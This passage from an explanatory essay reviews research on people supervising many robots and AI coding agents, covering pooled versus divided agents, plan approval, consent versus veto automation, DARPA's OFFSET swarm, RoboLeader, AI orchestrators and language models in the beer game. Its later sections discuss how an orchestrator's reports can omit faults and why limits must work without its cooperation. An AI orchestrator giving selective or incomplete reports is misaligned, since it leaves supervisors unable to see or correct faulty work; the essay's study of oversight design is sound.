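But a supervisor who picks up a colleague's agent has to find out what the colleague last told it. If that adds one minute to each three-minute interaction, the wait in the pool rises to 2.9 minutes and the pool no longer has an advantage.

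Experiments with robots found only small differences between dividing the robots and sharing them. In Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012), *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, 24 pairs of people searched for disaster victims, each pair using 24 simulated robots. In some pairs, each person controlled 12 robots, while the other pairs shared all 24. The number of victims they found didn't differ significantly. People who shared reported a lower workload and talked more, for about three minutes of a 25-minute session instead of one. Partners who shared also differed more in how many victims each found, so the stronger partner was probably taking on some of the other's work. In pairs that split the robots, nobody could step in if one person missed a victim.

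Two earlier studies with the same numbers of people and robots had opposite results. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) found that pairs who divided the robots did marginally better than pairs who shared them, covering more ground but finding no more victims. *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) found an advantage for sharing. However, some pairs assigned to share the robots split them anyway, and in others one person took charge while the partner assisted.

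These robots hardly depended on one another, so the experiments couldn't show the main drawback of using a pool for coding agents. If one supervisor tells the database agent to keep the name "phone" and another tells the page agent to switch to "phone_number", both instructions are reasonable, but together they break the pages. It would be safer to give one person all the agents that share a database and to pool the requests of agents whose work is unrelated. This is an inference from the couplings between agents, and no experiment has tested it.

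### Whether people judge parts better than wholes

Dividing a problem can also make it easier to see whether a solution is right. *Chapter 8* summarises Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, opening the safe takes an average of 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. The clicks help this much because they are reliable and the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others.

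AI researchers hoped for a similar benefit when people check work that is too long or difficult to judge as a whole. Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments on what it called *factored cognition*, in which each person spends a few minutes on a small piece of a problem without seeing the rest. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short sections, then summarising those summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. A person could judge each step without having read the book. Some of the finished summaries were good, but many read like lists of events. Each step can be accurate even though nobody has worked out what the book is about.

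*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes close to testing whether checking the parts of an agent's work helps people judge it. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent for six simulated errands, such as changing money or planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some approved or corrected each step, some did both, and some did neither.

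Afterwards, participants said whether they trusted the outcome. Their answers were right about 65 per cent of the time in all four groups, after He and colleagues excluded the plans that participants had made worse by editing. So approving every step didn't make people better judges of the result.

Checking the steps did let some people correct the agent's mistake. On the trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6 per cent of people who left everything to the agent got a correct result, compared with 23 per cent of those who checked the steps but couldn't edit the plan. Most of those who checked still ended up with the wrong trip, even though the wrong choice was visible in a single step, where this kind of checking ought to help most.

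The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the participants were paid volunteers who weren't planning real trips. They also saw the steps in order, as part of one task, which differs somewhat from giving separate pieces to separate judges. Still, the result resembles Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' finding that people who could check an answer requirement by requirement accepted as many wrong answers as before.

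### How good parts make a bad whole

Muku's invoice agents each did their own job correctly, and the combination failed. Some arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose a program has ten parts in a chain, with nine links between neighbours. Each part has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault and each link a 5 per cent chance, all independent. The chance that everything works is

0.98¹⁰ × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.51

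The supervisor raises that to 0.63 if she checks every part perfectly and ignores the links, and to 0.82 if she checks every link perfectly and ignores the parts. With other numbers the parts could matter more, but agents usually test their own part before reporting it finished, so the remaining faults will tend to be in the links.

Sometimes the mistake is in how the work is divided. Geng and Neubig compared two runs in which a manager agent and its engineers built the same library, minitorch. In one run, the manager assigned someone to autodiff.py, a file that much of the library depends on, and the code passed 34.3 per cent of the tests. In the other, it never assigned that file. The engineers worked on other files, and the code passed 8.7 per cent, about half of what a single agent managed. Because the missing task would have had no card on a dashboard of assigned tasks, every card could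 have been green in the failed run.

The format may also have to change after the agents have started. Suppose the database agent discovers at noon that some customers have two telephone numbers, so "phone_number" has to hold a list. The page agent has already spent two hours writing code that handles only one number. The plan the supervisor approved that morning no longer fits, and she can either stop the page agent or let it finish and convert the pages later.

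Programmers often make such changes safer by keeping the old format alongside the new one until every program has switched. The database would have both "phone" and "phone_number" for a while, and something would have to keep them consistent. The original rename would then have been harmless that morning. If the database also records which programs still read "phone", the mailing program will appear on the list the next time it runs. Because it runs monthly, the two programs look independent over a single day, as Simon's rooms do over an afternoon. The supervisor would therefore have to wait at least a month before deleting the old field.

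### Deciding in advance

A detailed specification fixes the formats and many other choices before any agent starts. Martinelli (2026) argues for this approach in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, building on programmer Adam Tornhill's remark that supervising five agents is more like juggling 50 tasks than five. Each request leaves many small questions open, such as what a page should show if a customer's account is blocked. An agent either stops to ask, which interrupts the supervisor, or guesses, which leaves a decision in the code that the supervisor may not notice. Martinelli recommends answering most of these questions in writing first.

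Martinelli sells training in this method and gives no data, but the reasoning is sound, though limited. One of Muku's experiments supports part of it. A project had two login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. New sessions of two Claude models always chose the wrong one until Muku gave them a record of the team's decision, and then they always chose the right one. There were only five runs for each model, but without the record an agent could probably only have guessed.

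Writing decisions down in advance also concentrates the risk. If the supervisor settles 40 of 50 questions beforehand, her agents interrupt her much less, but all five agents may build on any answer she gets wrong. She then depends on somebody having read the specification carefully, and an AI agent may well have drafted it.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people often trust a plan because it looks sensible. Three of the six plans were flawed, and participants judged about half of the plans correctly, the same score they would have got by trusting every plan. In the clearest case, the task was to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Participants had completed a tutorial on the format of plans. The plan failed for everyone who couldn't edit it, yet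 between 80 and 89 per cent of them trusted it.

The other flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if it lacked some detail, even when the agent could often fill it in. One such plan, for paying off a credit card, succeeded 78 per cent of the time when people left it alone, so trusting it was reasonable.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Editing improved the currency plan slightly and raised its success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But people also edited the three plans that were already correct, and on average made them worse. A supervisor who feels she ought to change something before approving a plan could also make a correct plan worse.

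Claude Code's users reject many of its plans, so programmers evidently don't approve everything. But they may be reacting to what a plan includes, and the danger is often in what it leaves out. "Rename the field and update every page that reads it" sounds complete and takes a second to approve, but it leaves out the mailing program. Like the map of links, the plan should show which code nobody has searched.

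## Giving part of the supervision to automation

When work departs from an approved plan, the supervisor can decide what to do herself or leave some of those decisions to her agents. The table lists four arrangements in order of how much authority they give the agents.

| Arrangement | What the person still decides | What she no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Whether each proposed action goes ahead | Options the agent considered and dropped |
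| Management by exception | Whether to stop an action before time runs out | Actions that go ahead while she is looking elsewhere |
| Commanding by goal or prepared plan | What to achieve, and within what limits | Which agent does what, and often why a step failed |
| Directing through an intermediate agent | Goals, priorities and whatever the agent refers to her | The other agents' work, except as the intermediate agent reports it |

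### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

Consent and exception are adjacent levels on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

In a 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, people supervised up to four simulated drones. Management by consent led to better performance and situation awareness than manual control or management by exception. But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that a drone can fly itself while a person chooses its targets, so a single label for the whole system doesn't show which decisions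 are automated.

In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, people did worst with the display that recommended schedule changes. They considered this display the closest to consent, though it didn't ask for approval of each action. People with the exception version scored about as well as those with the simpler displays, but they could make mistakes when headquarters cancelled a target by chat message. The automation still fired if the drone was at its assigned target, armed and on time. Only the operator knew the attack was wrong, and she had 30 seconds to stop it.

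Across all versions, people destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven in the busier session. They made more of these errors with the exception version than with the timeline or the recommendations, although the difference wasn't statistically significant with three people per version. People with the plain table of times and targets, who had to fire by hand, also made more of these errors, so automatic firing can't be the whole explanation.

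Whether consent is worth the wait depends on how much harm a bad action does. Suppose an agent waits four minutes for each approval, and each minute costs a dollar. One action in a thousand is harmful. The supervisor catches 60 per cent of harmful actions when she has to approve them and 20 per cent when she only has the chance to object. Consent pays for itself if a harmful action costs more than

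4 / (0.001 × (0.6 − 0.2)) = $10,000

If frequent requests for consent make the supervisor so inattentive that she catches only 30 per cent, the figure rises to $40,000. The numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense to ask for consent rarely and only for actions that could do serious damage.

### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that supervisors direct automation the way a sports captain directs a team, by calling a play that everyone has practised. In their design, called Playbook, the supervisor chooses each time whether to call the play as it stands, set some of its details or take over one player herself.

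In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in a game of capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots. People did better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand than when they could do only one, though their workload rose slightly. Flexible interfaces outperformed restricted ones with four robots but not with eight, perhaps because nobody had time to use the extra options.

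A supervisor who delegates in this way can also avoid some of the harm from late information. Brehmer's fire chiefs had this option but mostly did not use it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest test of plays so far was OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of two commanders during an OFFSET field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset and called tactics such as "surveil this building". Software then chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route.

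Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. It classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, as overload. The overload estimates came from eight of the 12 shifts with data. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, 16 per cent of estimates were overload.

The peaks depended more on what the commander was doing than on the number of vehicles. The highest estimate came while one commander was working out which vehicles were blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their task or been disabled by a simulated enemy. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when the network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue orders by hand. Delegation had removed most of the steering, but when something went wrong, the commander still had to find out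 what the vehicles had been doing.

The other commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. The software didn't distinguish real drones from simulated ones, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander also recalled "flying blind" at another point, when the team kept giving orders while the vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

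During the demonstration, with visitors watching, the commander also issued new tactics sooner than usual instead of giving blocked vehicles time to find another route by themselves. Later tactics sent out more vehicles and caused more blockages. The pattern resembles overcorrection, although nobody tested whether waiting would have worked better.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", but the "single human" had long experience and help from others, and some or all of the "100" vehicles were simulated. The two commanders had belonged to the development team for four years, and other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the network. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another OFFSET team divided its human work into five roles, including an engineer who monitored the condition of individual vehicles. On the demonstration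 day, the commander on Adams's team deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but the team had only 91 real ones ready, so at least 12 were simulated. On another day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at once, but all of them were simulated and so could not block one another.

The workload figures are also uncertain. The headset couldn't track the commanders' eyes, so the algorithm used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of one person supervising one large drone. That average can't rise when the display gets crowded, so the estimate could miss some overload. Stress appears to have pushed other parts of the estimate too high. The study also didn't count the commanders' mistakes, so a normal workload score doesn't show that they noticed everything they should have.

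### An agent between the person and the robots

Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes at the US Army Research Laboratory studied RoboLeader, a software agent that served as a more explicit go-between for the operator and the robots. When an area became hostile, RoboLeader found the robots whose routes crossed it, worked out detours that kept as much of each original route as possible, and showed the detours to the operator to approve or change. The operator didn't have to plan every route but still had to look for targets in the robots' video.

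In the first RoboLeader experiment (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, *RoboLeader*, 2010), 30 people managed four or eight robots. When RoboLeader took over some of the planning, people finished their missions about 13 per cent sooner but did no better at finding targets, which was still their job. People found fewer targets with eight robots than with four, with or without RoboLeader. RoboLeader helped more in a later experiment, where it took on the difficult part of the job. People who had to surround a moving target with their robots succeeded 63 per cent of the time by hand and 89 per cent with RoboLeader.

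The benefit varied from person to person in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), where participants managed a convoy while looking for threats around their own vehicle. Overall, more autonomy improved their performance and lowered their workload. But people with good spatial ability got worse at the highest level of autonomy, while people with poor spatial ability kept improving. People who rated themselves as poor at controlling their attention didn't benefit from the extra autonomy. Giving all supervisors the same degree of automation may therefore help some and hinder others.

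*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* tested versions of RoboLeader that were prone either to false alarms or to misses, and were correct either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The kind of mistake affected how well people did tasks that depend on visual scanning, such as finding targets.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on a simpler aid that pointed out targets. People with poor attentional control did worse than others when the aid missed many targets, but better when it raised many false alarms. They probably followed its alarms more closely, which works well when an aid seldom misses a target. The same people might rely heavily on an AI orchestrator's list of problems, which would be safe only if the list is nearly complete.

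### Orchestrators of AI agents

An orchestrator for AI agents resembles RoboLeader but decides much more. Oskar Groth, who runs a one-person software company, describes a layered version in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026). Each product has an orchestrator that starts other agents and follows up on their work, and a fresh agent reviews the changes. A higher-level orchestrator follows up on anything that has stalled and sends Groth a digest every morning. Groth previously had to copy bug reports from one agent to another and remember which agent was working on which part of the code.

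One product merged 662 proposed changes in five days. If Groth had spent five minutes on each, reading them would have taken about 55 hours. The account doesn't include the number of faulty changes, so it shows only how little of the work a person in this position can see.

Software doesn't get bored, but like people, it may have trouble returning to an unfinished task after working on others. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving seven coding agents 200 programming tasks from 19 projects. In one version of each session, the agent received all the requests for a task in a row. In the other, requests for four unfinished tasks from the same project came in between. Each task had its own copy of the code, so the agents could lose track only of what they had been asked and what they had done.

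On average, the agents completed 45.7 per cent of the tasks without interruption and 34.2 per cent with it, a fall of 11.5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Every agent did worse when interrupted, by between 6 and 15 points. The average loss was 14.9 points when the other tasks concerned different parts of the code and 8.1 when they concerned neighbouring files, but the two groups also contained different main tasks. In some sessions the agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks or forgot what remained to be done.

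Chang and colleagues then added a program that picked out the history relevant to the current task and kept a short record of its progress. The program raised one model's success rate in interrupted sessions from 31.5 to 47.0 per cent and another's from 43.0 to 48.5, which almost eliminated the effect of interruption. People also recover better from an interruption when they get a list of what has changed.

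The agents in this experiment wrote code and didn't supervise anyone. Interrupted sessions were also much longer, and the experiment didn't include an equally long session on a single task, so length may have caused some of the harm. An orchestrator that gives each task to a separate agent protects those agents from the problem. But the orchestrator receives reports about every task, and may mix them up unless it keeps separate records.

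### Language models in the beer game

Language models have also played the beer distribution game, in which people often forget the beer they have already ordered. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. The table gives each model's cost for 30 identical 25-week games, played without extra help.

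| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |

On average, Qwen-3's costs were 77 per cent lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33 per cent lower. Those percentages imply that a typical student team spent between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than a typical student game. A manager who watched only a few games could easily have misjudged the models.

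The models overreacted to backlogs and neglected orders still on their way, as Sterman's players did. Customer demand was identical in every game, yet the orders differed from game to game, and the differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. Taking the most common of 100 answers from the same model didn't steady the orders. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem was how the models decided, not random variation between answers. A supervisor who checks an orchestrator's decision by asking the same model the same question again may therefore get the same mistake.

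Adding an orchestrator that shared information but gave no instructions helped when it told every player the current customer demand, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by about 18 per cent. Sharing five weeks of history and an analysis of it worked less well for the more advanced models. Information about stocks and pending orders did little good and often made the swings worse, although Croson and Donohue's chart of stocks had helped people somewhat. Displays designed for human supervisors may therefore be unsuitable for AI supervisors.

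A fixed budget for orders was among the most effective measures. It cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4, but by only 3 per cent for Qwen-3, which needed it least. The limit worked by making the largest panic orders impossible, which required no better judgement from the model.

These are small models, and some date from 2025. Larger and newer ones may well count pending orders properly. The game also has only one kind of decision, so success in it is weak evidence that a model could supervise three coding agents.

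### Judging the orchestrator's reports

The main objection to orchestrators is that they replace one hard judgement with another. Instead of assessing three agents' work, the supervisor has to assess a fourth agent's selective account of it. If the orchestrator has misinterpreted something, its report will probably contain the same mistake. Summaries can also make people surer of wrong answers, as the ticked requirements in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. The orchestrator in Magentic-One often recorded that its agents were stuck without doing anything effective about it.

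A defender of orchestrators can reply that a supervisor with many agents can't read most of their work anyway. Suppose her agents make 100 changes a day, and five have serious faults. If she reads ten at random and spots every fault in them, she finds one faulty change every two days on average. If an orchestrator flags four of the faulty changes and nothing else, she finds four a day by reading those. She is much better off, even though the fifth is among the 96 changes she has been told are fine.

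To find out how often that happens, she has to read some unflagged changes too. If she read five at random each day, she would find a missed fault about once a month. That is too slow to protect customers, but after a few months she would have a rough idea of how many faults the orchestrator misses. Planting faults would give her a better estimate.

A second check adds most when it doesn't depend on the first. If the orchestrator misses 20 per cent of faults and an independent test misses 30 per cent, the two together miss 6 per cent. A second agent that reads the orchestrator's summary may miss everything the orchestrator missed, so the combined miss rate could still be 20 per cent. Tests written before the work began, or a search of the whole codebase for the old field name, are more independent than a second opinion from the same model.

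The reply is convincing for faults that such checks can detect, but weaker for mistakes about what the company wants, because a test can pass even when the orchestrator has pursued the wrong goal. No published experiment appears to have measured how many serious faults people catch with and without an orchestrator, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Which decisions to keep

*GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of agents for engineering and military operations, would leave people in charge of intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisation while aircraft handle fast estimation, coordination and movement. This is a design argument, but the experiments mostly suggest a similar division of work. RoboLeader was useful for planning routes, and the OFFSET commanders struggled most when they had to go back to choosing vehicles themselves. Work of this kind, such as assigning tasks to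 agents or restarting a stalled one, seems safe to delegate as long as mistakes are quick to notice and easy to undo.

A person should keep decisions that depend on information the agents don't have. The drone operators knew from the chat that a target was no longer wanted. A programmer may know from a meeting that the company is about to drop a product. Passing such information to the agents at once would be better still, but somebody will always know something the agents haven't been told.

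Actions that are serious and hard to reverse, such as deleting customer records or sending a mailing, should require the supervisor's consent. These requests should be few enough that the supervisor still reads each one. Where a backup is possible, approval is a poor substitute for it. In the running example, renaming the shared field should also require consent, because it affects every program that reads the field and nobody has a complete list of those programs.

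The supervisor should also set the limits herself, including how much the agents may spend and how many of them may run at once. The beer game suggests that such limits help even when the agents' judgement is poor. The limits have to work without the orchestrator's cooperation, because an orchestrator that decides which actions need her approval may fail to recognise one that does. For example, a database that requires her password for every deletion doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgement.

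With these rules, the orchestrator could have settled most of the morning's questions without her. It would have sent her only one request before 10:00, to rename "phone" throughout the company's code, and she could have had any unsearched folders checked before approving it.
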